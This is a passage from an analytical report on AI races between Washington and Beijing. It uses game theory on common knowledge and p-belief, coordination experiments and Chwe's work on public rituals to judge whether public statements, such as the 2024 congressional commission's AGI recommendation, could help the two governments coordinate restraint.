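Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, also in 1989, gave a more useful measure of how close people are to common knowledge. They replaced "knows" with "believes with probability at least p". Something is common p-belief when everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on without end. When p is close to 1, people can coordinate almost as they would with common knowledge. *Beyond unison*, a paper on making music together, applies the idea to performers standing in a circle, who can all see and hear one another. It is debatable whether they have common knowledge in the strict sense, but common p-belief with a high p may be enough.

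By this measure, the players in the electronic mail game never come close to common knowledge, because the unusual state is common p-belief only for p up to 47 percent, however many messages get through. The players have many levels of certainty followed by one level of serious doubt, which undermines all the levels below it.

A broadcast, by contrast, can establish common belief in a single event. Suppose two governments watch the same speech, and each is 95 percent sure that the other is watching. Each is also 95 percent sure that the other is in the same position and therefore 95 percent sure of the same things. The speech is then common 95-percent belief. The figure does not shrink with each level because the only doubt is whether the other government was watching.

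Common p-belief can be enough for restraint. Suppose it is common p-belief that both governments are willing to hold back. Suppose too that p is at least as high as the belief threshold, and that each government expects the other to hold back when this is common p-belief. Monderer and Samet showed that when something is common p-belief, each party gives a probability of at least p to its being common p-belief. Washington therefore gives a probability of at least p to the situation in which it expects Beijing to hold back. Since p meets the threshold, holding back is Washington's best choice. The same is true for Beijing, so neither gains by switching to racing.

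With a shared cost of 3, common 70-percent belief is enough, because a government then expects a payoff of 4.5 from holding back and 4.4 from racing. With a shared cost of 8, common 30-percent belief is enough, because the expected payoff is then −1.0 from holding back and −1.4 from racing.

This single figure covers both whether Beijing is willing and whether a willing Beijing trusts Washington. Beijing knows its own aims, so it can believe that both governments are willing only if it is willing itself. Washington's estimate of how likely Beijing is to believe this therefore already allows for the chance that Beijing is a committed racer. In the earlier example, the two doubts had separate figures, which had to be multiplied.

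The condition is necessary as well as sufficient, at least if the two governments have the same threshold and each correctly anticipates when the other would hold back. Only a willing government holds back, and only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. So whenever both hold back, their willingness must be common p-belief, with p at or above the threshold.

Even then, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as it did in Case 2, so the governments still need some reason to expect restraint instead.

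### Do people respond to common knowledge?

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people treat common knowledge differently from shared knowledge. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker paired participants as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work together, with the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making buns. Working together could pay more, but only if both chose it. Some participants learned privately that conditions were good. Others also learned that their partner knew, or that their partner knew that they knew. For the last group, a loudspeaker broadcast the news to everyone.

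Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports four experiments with 1,033 people in all. In Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas said that about 15 percent of people tried to cooperate when they had private knowledge, about 50 percent when they had shared knowledge and 85 percent when they had common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives slightly lower figures for the first two, about 10 percent and just under half. In both accounts, many more people tried to cooperate when a broadcast gave them common knowledge.

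Two findings noted by Bolander and colleagues fit the theory less well. Participants in such studies had trouble telling one level of shared knowledge from another, and in the butcher and baker experiments their attempts to coordinate did not vary with the payoffs. A player who compared the chance of cooperation with a belief threshold would have responded to both the level of shared knowledge and the payoffs, but the participants seem to have responded to whether the news was public.

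The effect also appears in larger groups. *Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game* reports two preregistered studies with 4,111 participants, in which groups received a benefit only if enough members contributed. People were more likely to contribute when the required level was common knowledge than when each knew it privately.

These experiments varied what people knew about the payoffs. Washington and Beijing are more likely to be unsure whether the other side trusts them. Jansson and Eriksson (2015) tested this kind of uncertainty directly in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*. Students at Stockholm University played an assurance game for money. Cooperating earned a player 150 kronor if the partner also cooperated and nothing otherwise. Not cooperating earned 100 kronor whatever the partner did, so the belief threshold is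 again two thirds.

In the first experiment, 234 students answered questions about how much they trusted people in general, and the researchers labelled each as a high or low truster. When players knew their partner's label, they cooperated 58 percent of the time with high trusters and 31 percent with low trusters. They also responded to what their partner knew about them. When both players knew a player's label, high trusters cooperated 52 percent of the time and low trusters 31 percent. A player's actual level of trust made little difference when the partner did not know it.

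In the second experiment, with 104 students, Jansson and Eriksson assigned the labels at random and told the players so. The labels therefore carried no information about the players, yet they had an even larger effect. Players cooperated 67 percent of the time with partners labelled high trusters and 27 percent with those labelled low. When both players knew the player's own label, players cooperated 59 percent of the time if labelled high trusters and 25 percent if labelled low. The last two figures are relevant to the doubt about whether leaders reason as far as a third-order belief, as Case 3 requires. These students were responding to what their partner would think about how much they trusted the partner, although they may simply have taken the label as a cue for what both would do.

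Even so, the labels did not quite make cooperation worthwhile. A player whose partner cooperates 59 percent of the time can expect about 89 kronor from cooperating, less than the 100 available for certain. A common belief about trust changed many people's choices but did not raise the rate of cooperation to the threshold.

### Mistaking shared knowledge for common knowledge

Rubinstein's reasoning leads players to give up on coordinating even when both know a great deal. Bolander and colleagues tested whether people reason this way in a game with a similar structure but no messages. Two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to meet for coffee in the canteen, but can do so only if both arrive before 9:00. Otherwise, both should go to their offices. Each must guess where the other will go.

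Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows that the colleague came at either 8:40 or 9:00, so the canteen is risky. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time, but the colleague may have come at 8:50 and be facing that risk. Someone who arrives at 8:30 has to worry that the colleague came at 8:40 and is worrying about an 8:50 arrival. Five such steps lead from 8:10 to 9:00, each to an arrival time that one of the players cannot rule out. By Aumann's definition, it is therefore never common knowledge that both have time for coffee, however early they arrive. The only strategy that rules out a mismatch is for both always to go to their offices.

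The researchers recruited 680 people for the main experiment through the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants started with a bonus of $10 and played up to ten rounds. They could lose as much as $9.21 in a single round by ending up in different places, and as little as one cent by meeting in the canteen. Two more groups, of 80 and 42 students at the Technical University of Denmark, played up to 30 rounds without pay, bringing the total to 802.

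If two players had always gone to their offices, and been as certain of it as the game allowed, each would have kept $9.80. The paid participants kept $2.36 on average, and more than half lost everything. Pairs met in the canteen more than 80 percent of the time when both players arrived before 8:50, but nearly half ended up in different places when one player arrived at 8:50. Players chose the canteen about 90 percent of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50, and these rates changed little with experience. Afterwards, fewer than 4 percent of participants recognised that no arrival time was early enough to be safe. When asked about an arrival at 8:10, 89 percent said it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00, though some may have been using the phrase in its everyday sense.

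Bolander and colleagues call this the curse of shared knowledge, because people mistake a few levels of shared knowledge for common knowledge and risk large losses as a result. But most of these choices were reasonable given how others played. If the colleague's two possible arrival times are equally likely, a player who arrived at 8:40 had about a 75 percent chance of finding the colleague in the canteen, and a player who arrived at 8:50 had about a 45 percent chance. The penalty for going alone was the same in both places, so the best choice was usually to go wherever the colleague was more likely to be. That favoured the canteen at 8:40 and neither place strongly at 8:50. People behaved roughly this way, and their losses came from having no common rule for the borderline case.

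This also limits what we can infer from the game about an arms race. A player who goes to the office alone receives the full penalty, while a government that races alone is protected from being left behind. A cautious government therefore has a safer option than the players had, and might give up on coordination sooner.

### How people recognise a public event

De Freitas and colleagues (2026) studied how people come to see something as common knowledge when they cannot think through more than a few levels of belief about belief. Participants read about or watched two characters and judged what one of them believed about the other's beliefs, but made no choices of their own.

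The first study had 60 participants after exclusions. In one version of its story, Edward and his neighbour Sally saw a car crash together while watering their garden. In another, Sally heard about the crash from her roommate, who also told her that Edward had seen it, but Edward did not know she had been told. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward held various beliefs. When the two had seen the crash together, average certainty was 88 percent for the belief that a crash had happened, 76 percent for the belief that Sally knew Edward was aware of it, and 73 percent for a belief with six levels. Certainty about the deeper beliefs was much lower when the two had learned about the crash separately.

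The researchers then presented a belief with 18 levels, far too long for anyone to follow, and asked whether Edward and Sally would be justified in holding beliefs of that kind, however many levels were added. Of the participants, 63 percent said yes when the characters had witnessed the event together, and 23 percent said yes when only one character knew that the other knew. In the second study, which used cartoons and had 57 participants, 90 percent said yes when the characters openly saw the event together, and 18 percent said yes when each saw it while hidden from the other.

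People can therefore recognise common knowledge from the way an event happens, much as Lewis's account suggests, without working through the levels. But between a sixth and a quarter of participants also saw common knowledge where there was none. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake when they designed the second study. They assumed that a character had one more level of knowledge than the story supported, and the third researcher caught the error. Both samples were small, and attributing a belief to a character in a story differs greatly from risking something on that belief.

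The experiments suggest that Rubinstein's proof poorly predicts how most people behave. Many people coordinate with much less shared knowledge than the theory requires, and public information makes them much more willing to try. The proof is a better guide to where coordination fails. In the canteen game, coordination failed at the boundary, where one player could not tell whether the other had enough information to act, which is the doubt that Rubinstein's reasoning depends on.

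### From participants to governments

These studies provide some evidence about governments, because people run governments. If students and online workers respond to whether information is public, and to whether a partner trusts them, presidents and their advisers probably do too. The results also show that real people can use common knowledge, despite the objection that it is too demanding. But we can't apply the figures to Washington and Beijing. For example, 85 percent of participants cooperated after hearing a loudspeaker, but a joint announcement would not necessarily have an 85 percent chance of producing restraint.

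The most important difference is that participants could trust the loudspeaker announcement, because the researchers making it had set the payoffs themselves. Governments must persuade each other that they are willing to show restraint, and a government committed to racing has reason to make the same announcement as a willing one. A president's speech can therefore make his promise of restraint common knowledge without making his sincerity common knowledge.

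Even in a laboratory, researchers cannot be certain they have created common knowledge. *Best practices in replication*, a study of coordination experiments, calls this impossible and uses the more modest term "common information". In the original version of one experiment, participants heard the instructions read aloud. In a replication, they read the same instructions silently on their own screens, so nobody could tell what the others had read. If such a small change can remove the condition an experiment is meant to test, two governments that each receive the same warning from their own intelligence services should not assume it is common knowledge between them.

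It is less clear how higher stakes would affect the results. They could make people reason more carefully, which might prevent the mistakes made in the canteen game or might make coordination harder. When both players arrived early, most met successfully because they did not follow the argument to its end. An analyst who did follow it would advise going to the office, and the equivalent advice in an AI race is to keep racing.

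Governments can also talk for as long as they like, which most of these experiments did not allow. But if they talk only in private, they may end up like the hikers, with many assurances and no way of knowing whether the last one was understood. The canteen results suggest that officials could easily take such an exchange as settling the matter. That would help if both governments did so, but if only one did, it would hold back alone.

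## How do public events create common knowledge?

For nearly thirty years the Egyptian government kept the price of a loaf of bread the same. When President Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, people rioted. The government then saved money in quieter ways, such as gradually shrinking the loaves and replacing some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Anyone could notice that their own loaf had shrunk, but they couldn't tell how many other people had noticed. If the price had risen, everyone would have known at once that everyone else knew.

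In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Chwe shows that how people learn something matters, as well as what they learn. He treats protest as an assurance game, in which each person wants to join only if enough others do. People deciding whether to join need common knowledge, which they can get from a public event, where witnesses can see that the others are witnessing it too.

Chwe had made the general argument three years earlier in *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (1998). Scholars usually explain ceremonies and other cultural practices by their meaning or content. Chwe argued that scholars should also consider publicity, by which he meant the creation of common knowledge. For example, an e-mail copied openly to ten people has the same content as one sent to them as blind copies, but only the open copy lets each recipient see who else received it.

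### Ceremonies, circles and repetition

Chwe's main application is political authority. People are more willing to support a ruler if they expect others to do so. In an extreme case he takes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, everyone in a group obeys one man only because each believes that all the others will. Such a ruler depends on his subjects' beliefs about each other, and ceremonies can shape those beliefs.

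Elizabeth I, for example, toured England in processions that featured townsmen dressed as virtues such as Wisdom and Justice. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz attributed the power of royal tours to their symbols, which connected the monarch to what the people held sacred. Chwe notes that monarchs in England, Java and Morocco all went on tour, although their symbols had little in common. He argues that they toured because only so many people can stand in one place. A tour reached many more, and each onlooker knew that people elsewhere on the route had seen or would see the same thing.

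The same mechanism can weaken a ruler. In Chile, Ricardo Lagos went on live national television and accused General Pinochet of torture and assassination. Thousands of Chileans had been saying much the same in private for fifteen years, so the accusation was hardly new, but viewers now knew that the whole country had heard it.

Seating can also help create common knowledge. The architect of the city hall in Fort Worth, Texas, arranged the seats in inward-facing circles so that audience members could see both the council and each other's reactions. Organisers of festivals during the French Revolution also favoured circles. A circle may symbolise unity, and Chwe points out that it also lets each person check that everyone else is paying attention.

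A circle can have this effect even when nobody wants it. At Stateville prison in Illinois, the cells of one building form a ring around a guard tower. Joseph Ragen, the warden from 1936 to 1961, noted that every prisoner could see when the tower guard's back was turned, so he posted other guards elsewhere in the building. Chwe adds that if prisoners had overpowered the tower guard, all the others would have seen it, and each would have known that the rest had seen it.

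Repeating a message makes people more likely to hear it and gives each listener reason to think that others have probably heard it. Rituals often follow a fixed sequence, so someone whose attention wanders can still work out what everyone else heard. In the 1920s, the makers of the mouthwash Listerine advertised in magazines and newspapers with a combined readership of 110 million a month. Readers could infer from the scale of the campaign that other people were seeing it too.

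These are all interpretations of past events. Rouchier, in a 2002 review also titled *Rational Ritual*, objects that Chwe can explain his cases only after the fact and cannot be sure he has covered all the relevant ones. Chwe's work on advertising answers part of this objection, because he makes a prediction there and tests it.

### What advertisers pay for a shared audience

Apple introduced the Macintosh computer in 1984 with a commercial during the Super Bowl, the American football final and the most popular regular programme on American television. The Macintosh was incompatible with other personal computers, so it would be much more useful if many people bought it. Viewers learned about the computer from the commercial, and because the commercial aired during the Super Bowl, they also knew that millions of other possible buyers were watching.

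Chwe calls a product "social" if people are more likely to buy it when others do. Some products, like the Macintosh, are social for technical reasons, and others are social because people use them around other people. From 1989 to 2000, the Super Bowl carried 86 commercials for beer, 71 for soft drinks and 70 for cars, but only two each for batteries, breakfast cereals and motor oil. The job-listing site Monster.com, which is useful to job seekers only if employers use it too, advertised during the game and during Barbara Walters's interview with Monica Lewinsky. This suggests it was paying to reach a huge audience rather than football fans in particular.

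To test the idea more carefully, Chwe examined where 119 brands advertised on the three main American networks during three months in 1988 and 1989. He classed 18 of them as social: 13 beers, two makes of computer, a pizza chain, a wine and the US Army. If audiences create common knowledge, advertisers of social products should prefer popular programmes and be willing to pay extra for them. Their commercials did reach more households, an average of 7.1 million compared with 5.6 million for the other brands, and cost more per thousand households, $10.20 compared with $5.40.

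Much of that difference arises because popular programmes attract viewers whom advertisers value more. After Chwe allowed for viewers' age, sex, income and region, and for how many different households each campaign reached in a month, the extra cost for social brands fell to $1.17 per thousand households, or about 20 percent. Bigger budgets don't seem to explain the rest, because many other brands spent similar amounts in total but less per household.

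The remaining 20 percent modestly supports the theory. Chwe admits that his sample was neither random nor representative, and that he may have measured something about beer drinkers. His prices were estimates by the ratings company Nielsen, not records of sales. Advertisers' spending is also only indirect evidence that common knowledge changed what viewers did, because it reflects what advertisers believed about audiences.

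### A radio drama in a Mexican village

Arias (2019, *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*) tested the effect on audiences more directly. In 2013, working with UNESCO, he ran an experiment in San Bartolomé Quialana, an indigenous community of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico. He used a 57-minute audio soap opera, set in the village, about a loving husband who becomes violent. The script presented its message as the community's own belief, with lines saying that the citizens of Quialana thought it was wrong to beat women.

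The village loudspeaker broadcast the drama one Saturday evening, but hills kept the sound from reaching part of the village. Arias invited a random selection of households within range to a communal listening session next to the town hall. He gave a random selection of households out of range the drama on a CD, which they played at home without being told that others were hearing it. Over the next few days, interviewers surveyed 340 people in 200 households. The table compares three groups with the 103 people who lived out of range and received nothing, adjusting for age, sex, education and distance from the town hall.

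| Group | People surveyed | Belief that the community sees violence against women as a serious problem | Would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife | Signed a petition for a support group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to the communal session | 96 | +0.63 standard deviations | +14 points | +16 points |
| Within range, not invited | 82 | +0.43 standard deviations | +10 points | +1 point |
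| Given the CD | 59 | −0.14 standard deviations | −4 points | −3 points |

The three results for people invited to the session were statistically significant. The loudspeaker alone clearly changed what people thought their neighbours believed. Its effect on whether they said they would step in was less certain, and it had almost no effect on whether they signed the petition. People given the CD heard the same claims about what the village believed, but they heard them on their own, and none of their results were statistically significant.

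The comparison between public and private listening matters most here, but it is the weakest part of the design. Arias randomised who received an invitation or a CD, but the hills determined who could hear the loudspeaker. The two parts of the village were similar in the characteristics he could check, though he acknowledges that they may have differed in others. The CD group was also small. On an index combining all the survey measures, the CD's effect is uncertain enough that it could be as large as the loudspeaker's, although a direct comparison narrowly favours the loudspeaker.

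Only about a quarter of the households invited to the session sent anyone, so much of the effect of an invitation may have come from learning that there would be a public event. All the results except the petition come from interviews, so they may reflect what people had learned was acceptable to say. Still, a change in what people think they can say in front of others is close to what Chwe's theory predicts. The experiment covered one norm in one village, so it is better evidence that publicity can matter than of how much it usually does.

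Arias also found, unexpectedly, that people invited to the session were more pessimistic than the CD listeners about whether violence would decline in the next generation. He suggests that the broadcast may have made it public both that villagers should reject violence and that violence was common. A public appeal to stop an AI race could have the same side effect, since it would also make it public that a race is under way.

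### What publicity leaves open

Publicity alone does not determine what people will do. Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, imagines millions of people who would each join a march if a million others did. He says organisers must create common knowledge to get them to march. But even if it is common knowledge that everyone would like the march to succeed, staying at home remains an equilibrium, just as mutual racing did in the earlier examples.

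People also need to know which outcome to expect. In China, members of societies opposed to footbinding publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledge specified the new behaviour as well as making it public. It also made the behaviour easier to adopt, because parents no longer had to fear that their daughters could not marry. Footbinding had lasted for more than a thousand years and largely ended within a generation.

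When a public event does not make the expected action clear, the crowd may choose a different one. In an example Chwe takes from the philosopher Michel Foucault, states held public executions to display their power, but the crowds sometimes rescued the condemned. People were supposed to see at the gathering that the others would obey, but they could also see that the others were ready to resist.

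Other scholars explain rituals by emotion. Some argue that rhythm and repetition put everyone present into a similar state of excitement, which makes it easier for them to act together. Chwe replies that if excitement were enough, people could be excited separately and wouldn't need to gather. He adds that someone who sings a national anthem alone can still feel united with others, just from knowing that they are singing it too. This is a good argument that emotion is not the whole explanation, but emotion could still matter. Fear or pride could easily affect how two governments respond to an event that both have watched.

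Audiences can also interpret the same event differently. Lyndon Johnson's 1964 campaign ran a television commercial in which a girl counts daisy petals before a nuclear countdown and an explosion. It never mentioned his opponent, Barry Goldwater, but many viewers already feared that Goldwater might use nuclear weapons and could expect other viewers to make the connection. A viewer who knew nothing about the campaign would have missed the message.

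Chwe discusses several cases in which a society's existing symbols and history determine what a public event means, so Rouchier's complaint that he ignores them is too harsh. In Nigeria in 1976, for example, a proposal for a federal Islamic court of appeal threatened to cause a religious conflict. In the Yoruba states, where Christians and Muslims were about equally numerous, people tended to take sides by ancestral city rather than religion. Yoruba Christians did not feel threatened because they knew that Yoruba Muslims would not treat the proposal as a call to arms, whereas other Nigerians had no such assurance about each other.

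### The difference between "it was said" and "it is so"

A public statement makes it common knowledge that someone said something, but not that it is true. A false statement can change what people expect of each other just as well as a true one. Chwe gives the example of Harry Reichenbach, an early theatre publicist working for a theatre owner in Bridgeport, Connecticut. When he learned that a rival theatre would open with two plays, he placed a newspaper advertisement saying his client would not revive them because half the town already knew the lines. Nobody in Bridgeport had seen either play, but readers now thought that everyone else had.

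A public promise of restraint is evidence of willingness to hold back only if a government committed to racing would be less likely to make it. Suppose Beijing sees a 60 percent chance that Washington is willing to hold back, and the president then promises restraint on live television. A willing president would certainly make the promise. If Beijing thinks a committed racer would certainly make it too, its estimate stays at 60 percent. If Beijing thinks a committed racer would make it only half the time, its estimate rises to 75 percent. The speech is equally public in both cases, but only the second estimate exceeds the two-thirds belief threshold in the RAND example with a shared cost of 3.

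When an official publicly says that two countries are in a race, it becomes common knowledge that he said so, but not that he is right. He may be mistaken, or may be trying to win a larger budget. Even if the statement was false when he made it, both governments may start racing if each thinks the other will act on it.

### When the witnesses are rivals

Most of Chwe's examples concern members of one community, such as subjects, voters or customers. He notes that royal tours were for "domestic" consumption, unlike the scent marks that animals use to keep rivals away. But one of his examples involves two people who fear each other. In his autobiographical *Black Boy* (1945), Richard Wright describes how a white foreman told him that Harrison, another Black employee, was waiting for him with a knife. The foreman told Harrison the same thing about Wright. When Wright wanted to talk to Harrison,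 the foreman advised him to let some of the white men talk to him instead. Wright found Harrison anyway, and they discovered that neither was angry, although Harrison was already carrying an open knife.

Wright and Harrison could settle the matter in one conversation because neither had anything to gain from attacking the other. Rouchier similarly objects to Chwe that people who want to know what others think can usually just ask. But if a government asks its rival whether it is racing, the answer will be cheap talk, meaning a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker and binds nobody.

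Rival governments also find it harder to tell what the other has noticed than people in a circle, who can watch each other's faces. Officials in Washington often learn of a speech in Beijing through translations and summaries, and officials in Beijing cannot easily tell which parts reached anyone senior. The speech may also have been meant for someone else. A politician who tells voters that their country must win may only be asking for their support, but the rival's officials hear it too and have to decide how seriously to take it. The politician then has to guess what they decided.

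No single speaker has authority over both sides. Schelling compared the power to coordinate people to that of the caller at a square dance. The dancers may dislike the dance he calls, but while he has the microphone they cannot dance anything else. Two rival states have no shared caller. A president can tell his own officials what to do, but he can only suggest to the other government what to expect, and its leader may publicly suggest the opposite. A joint statement avoids this problem, though one or both sides may not mean it.

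Audience size matters less for two governments than it did for Apple, because each government needs to know only about the other, while each Macintosh buyer needed many others to buy one. A large audience can still help indirectly, because neither leadership is likely to have missed something the whole world has heard.

### Five conditions for judging a public text about AI

Chwe does not provide a test for whether a speech, report or essay has created common knowledge between rivals. The following conditions are this report's own reading of his work, adapted to two governments.

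1. It reaches the people who decide on both sides. Millions of other readers do not make up for a leader who never hears of it.
2. Each side can see that the other has been reached. Without this, two governments that have read the same document are like Egyptians who each noticed a smaller loaf.
3. Its meaning is plain to both. As the Nigerian case shows, each side also needs to know how the other will understand it.
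4. The speaker has authority and cannot disown it. During the 1996 Republican primary, a company working for Bob Dole's campaign made more than ten thousand calls attacking a rival's tax plan, and the callers said they were from "Iowa Farm Families". Voters who received one could not easily tell who was speaking, or who else had been called.
5. It is repeated. If there is a 60 percent chance that the rival's leaders notice any one speech, there is a 97 percent chance that they notice at least one of four. This assumes that each speech has a separate chance of getting through, which would not be true if, for example, the rival's officials never translated any of them.

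The fourth condition draws least on Chwe, who is more interested in how ceremonies create authority than in whether a speaker already has it. It matters more between rivals because a government that has spoken officially has more to lose by doing the opposite. It is therefore the only one of the five that gives much reason to believe the speaker, though even that reason may be weak. The other four concern only whether both sides know what was said.

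All five are matters of degree, and a text can meet some of them without the rest. A private citizen's essay might reach both leaderships and be clear to them, but either government could say the writer did not speak for it. A confidential letter from one leader to another carries authority, but its sender may not know whether the other leader read it.

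## What have governments and congressional commissions said in public?

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. American officials and their advisers have described AI as a race with China in several other public texts, before and since. These texts differ a good deal in what they commit anyone to, so a foreign government has to work out whether each one is a recommendation, a policy, a slogan or a commitment. A recommendation is advice that Congress or the president can ignore, while a policy is a decision that officials have instructions to carry out. A slogan describes a situation or an aim without specifying any action, and a commitment is a promise that its maker would be worse off for breaking.

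### An early warning

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to study AI and defence, issued its final report in 2021. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and many of its members came from the industry, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer. The commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." It called for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment.

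The advice in the commission's 2021 report was not binding, but some of it became policy. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. WIRED traced much of the work behind these controls to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. A Chinese analyst who dismissed the report as mere advice would have been badly prepared for the restrictions, so the next commission's advice deserved attention abroad even though it had no legal force.

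### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The main example is the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), submitted on 19 November 2024 by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade and economic relations with China affect national security. The commissioners made 32 recommendations and singled out ten as the most important. The first of the ten was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

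They suggested that Congress let the government sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also suggested that the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

Leaders of both parties in Congress choose the twelve commissioners. In 2024 Robin Cleveland chaired the commission and Reva Price was her deputy. The other members included Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton, and Randall Schriver, a former Pentagon official. Michael Kuiken, who had worked for the Senate Democrats, proposed the AGI programme. Jacob Helberg, who later joined the State Department, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir. Palantir sells AI software to armed forces, so it had an obvious interest in military spending on AI, but Helberg had only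 one of the twelve votes. The commissioners voted unanimously for the report as a whole, so the vote does not show how strongly each of them felt about AGI.

The commissioners' definition of AGI is ambiguous. They defined it as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and said these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first description is close to the usual meaning of AGI, but the second describes superintelligence. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who criticised the report on the day it came out, asked which they meant. A government that took the recommendation literally could not tell when its programme had succeeded, and a rival would not know whether to fear AGI or superintelligence.

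The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also ambiguous. Kuiken later explained it mainly as a model for procurement. He said the space race, the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project all used contracts with industry to reach a goal. In November 2024, foreign readers saw the word "racing" next to a reference to a secret wartime project that produced a weapon, without this explanation.

The recommendation is also unconditional. The commissioners did not suggest that the United States might hold back if China did, or discuss the possibility that neither country would build AGI. The British officers who planned a railway near the Persian border in 1903 also left out the possibility that neither side would build. A government willing to hold back if China did might still fund such a programme as insurance, but nothing in the text would help Beijing distinguish it from a government committed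 to racing.

### What evidence did the commission give?

Helberg told Reuters that China "is racing towards AGI". If the commission had published evidence for this, it would probably be in the report's third chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The chapter draws on the commission's hearing of 1 February 2024, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, where Helberg gave an opening statement.

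The chapter contains plenty of evidence that China wanted to lead the world in AI. The commissioners cited an estimate that state-led investment in the Chinese chip industry had passed $150 billion since 2014. They described a national network meant to pool computing power from data centres, on which the government had spent about $6.2 billion and others more than $28 billion. By June 2024, some analysts thought two Chinese models were about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4.

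But in the chapter, the commissioners judged that China was having "mixed success" and that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. One estimate they cited put Chinese firms about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Alibaba's chairman said Chinese firms were at least two years behind in AI. The commissioners also thought censorship might hold Chinese models back, because companies have to train them on restricted data and test them for politically unsafe answers.

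None of this concerns AGI in particular. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He concluded that the commission had published no evidence for Helberg's claim. He did not claim to know that China was not racing, but the Chinese plans he had read looked to him more like ordinary industrial policy.

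Lovely also listed technical mistakes. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and wrote that generative models can "transmit algorithms into text", which makes no sense. Both phrases are in the chapter. They suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the AI pages, even though the report put AI first. But they are little evidence about China, and the commissioners could still be right that AGI would matter enormously.

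The missing evidence is the more serious criticism, though how serious depends on whether a Chinese AGI programme would have left visible signs. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone initially puts the chance that such a programme exists at 50 percent. If the commission had a 50 percent chance of finding signs of a real programme, finding none lowers the chance that one exists to about 33 percent. If the commission had only a 10 percent chance of finding signs, finding none lowers it only to about 47 percent. The commission also received classified briefings, so its members may have known things they could not publish. That might justify their own belief, but readers could not check Helberg's claim.

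In another of its ten main recommendations, the commission asked for a classified assessment of how well American intelligence could detect Chinese preparations for war. It could also have asked for an assessment of whether China was trying to build AGI, but it did not do so in any of the ten.

### The commissioners' reasons

Kuiken and Schriver explained their thinking in an interview with Axios (2025), published on 4 February. Kuiken said that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. When he proposed the programme, he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

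His warning soon looked well founded. In January 2025, two months after the report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model which showed that Chinese developers could come close to the best American systems despite the export controls. But R1 was a company's work, and it did not show that the Chinese government had an AGI programme.

Another weakness of Kuiken's argument is that if evidence of a Chinese programme and a lack of such evidence are both reasons to race, nothing China does can change the conclusion. In terms of the belief threshold, the commissioners would be fixing their estimate of Chinese restraint near zero. If Beijing understood this, it would have little reason to hold back where Americans could see it.

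The commissioners' view of diplomacy is consistent with this. In the 2024 report, they noted that the United States and China had agreed in late 2023 to cooperate in a few areas, including AI. They also wrote that China was using the promise of talks on narrow subjects to derail American competition policy. Someone who believes this will tend to treat a Chinese offer of restraint as a trick. They may be right, since a country committed to racing would have good reason to make such an offer.

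When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that most people would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. He accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way". The question was about the shared danger, which is c in the RAND model, but his answer was mostly about the value of coming first, which is A − B. If c were large enough, racing could be a mistake even if coming first were worth a great deal. Schriver said he worried more about an America "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead. Neither commissioner indicated how large he thought c was.

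### What became of the recommendation

Eleven weeks after the report came out, Axios reported that Congress was largely occupied with a budget bill and that the commissioners were still presenting their proposals to lawmakers and officials. Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up later.

A year after the original proposal, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission again singled out ten recommendations in its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), dated 18 November. None of the nine it published asks for an AGI programme. This change in priorities is hard to attribute to new members, because eight of the twelve commissioners, including Kuiken, had also signed the 2024 report.

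AI appears in the nine mainly in connection with chips. The commission wanted advanced chips to contain devices that would reveal whether the chips had been diverted to China. It also wanted American suppliers to stop selling the most powerful exportable chips to Chinese customers and rent out access through the cloud instead. Suppliers would have to verify customers' identities and report suspicious use.

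The commission also applied the language of racing to quantum computing. It proposed a national goal called "Quantum First" for 2030, and wrote that for this purpose it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build quantum computers able to break codes. It added that China was probably hiding its most advanced work. Kuiken had made the same assumption about AI, and here the commission openly stated it as one. That is more honest than presenting it as a finding, although the recommendation is just as hard for China to influence.

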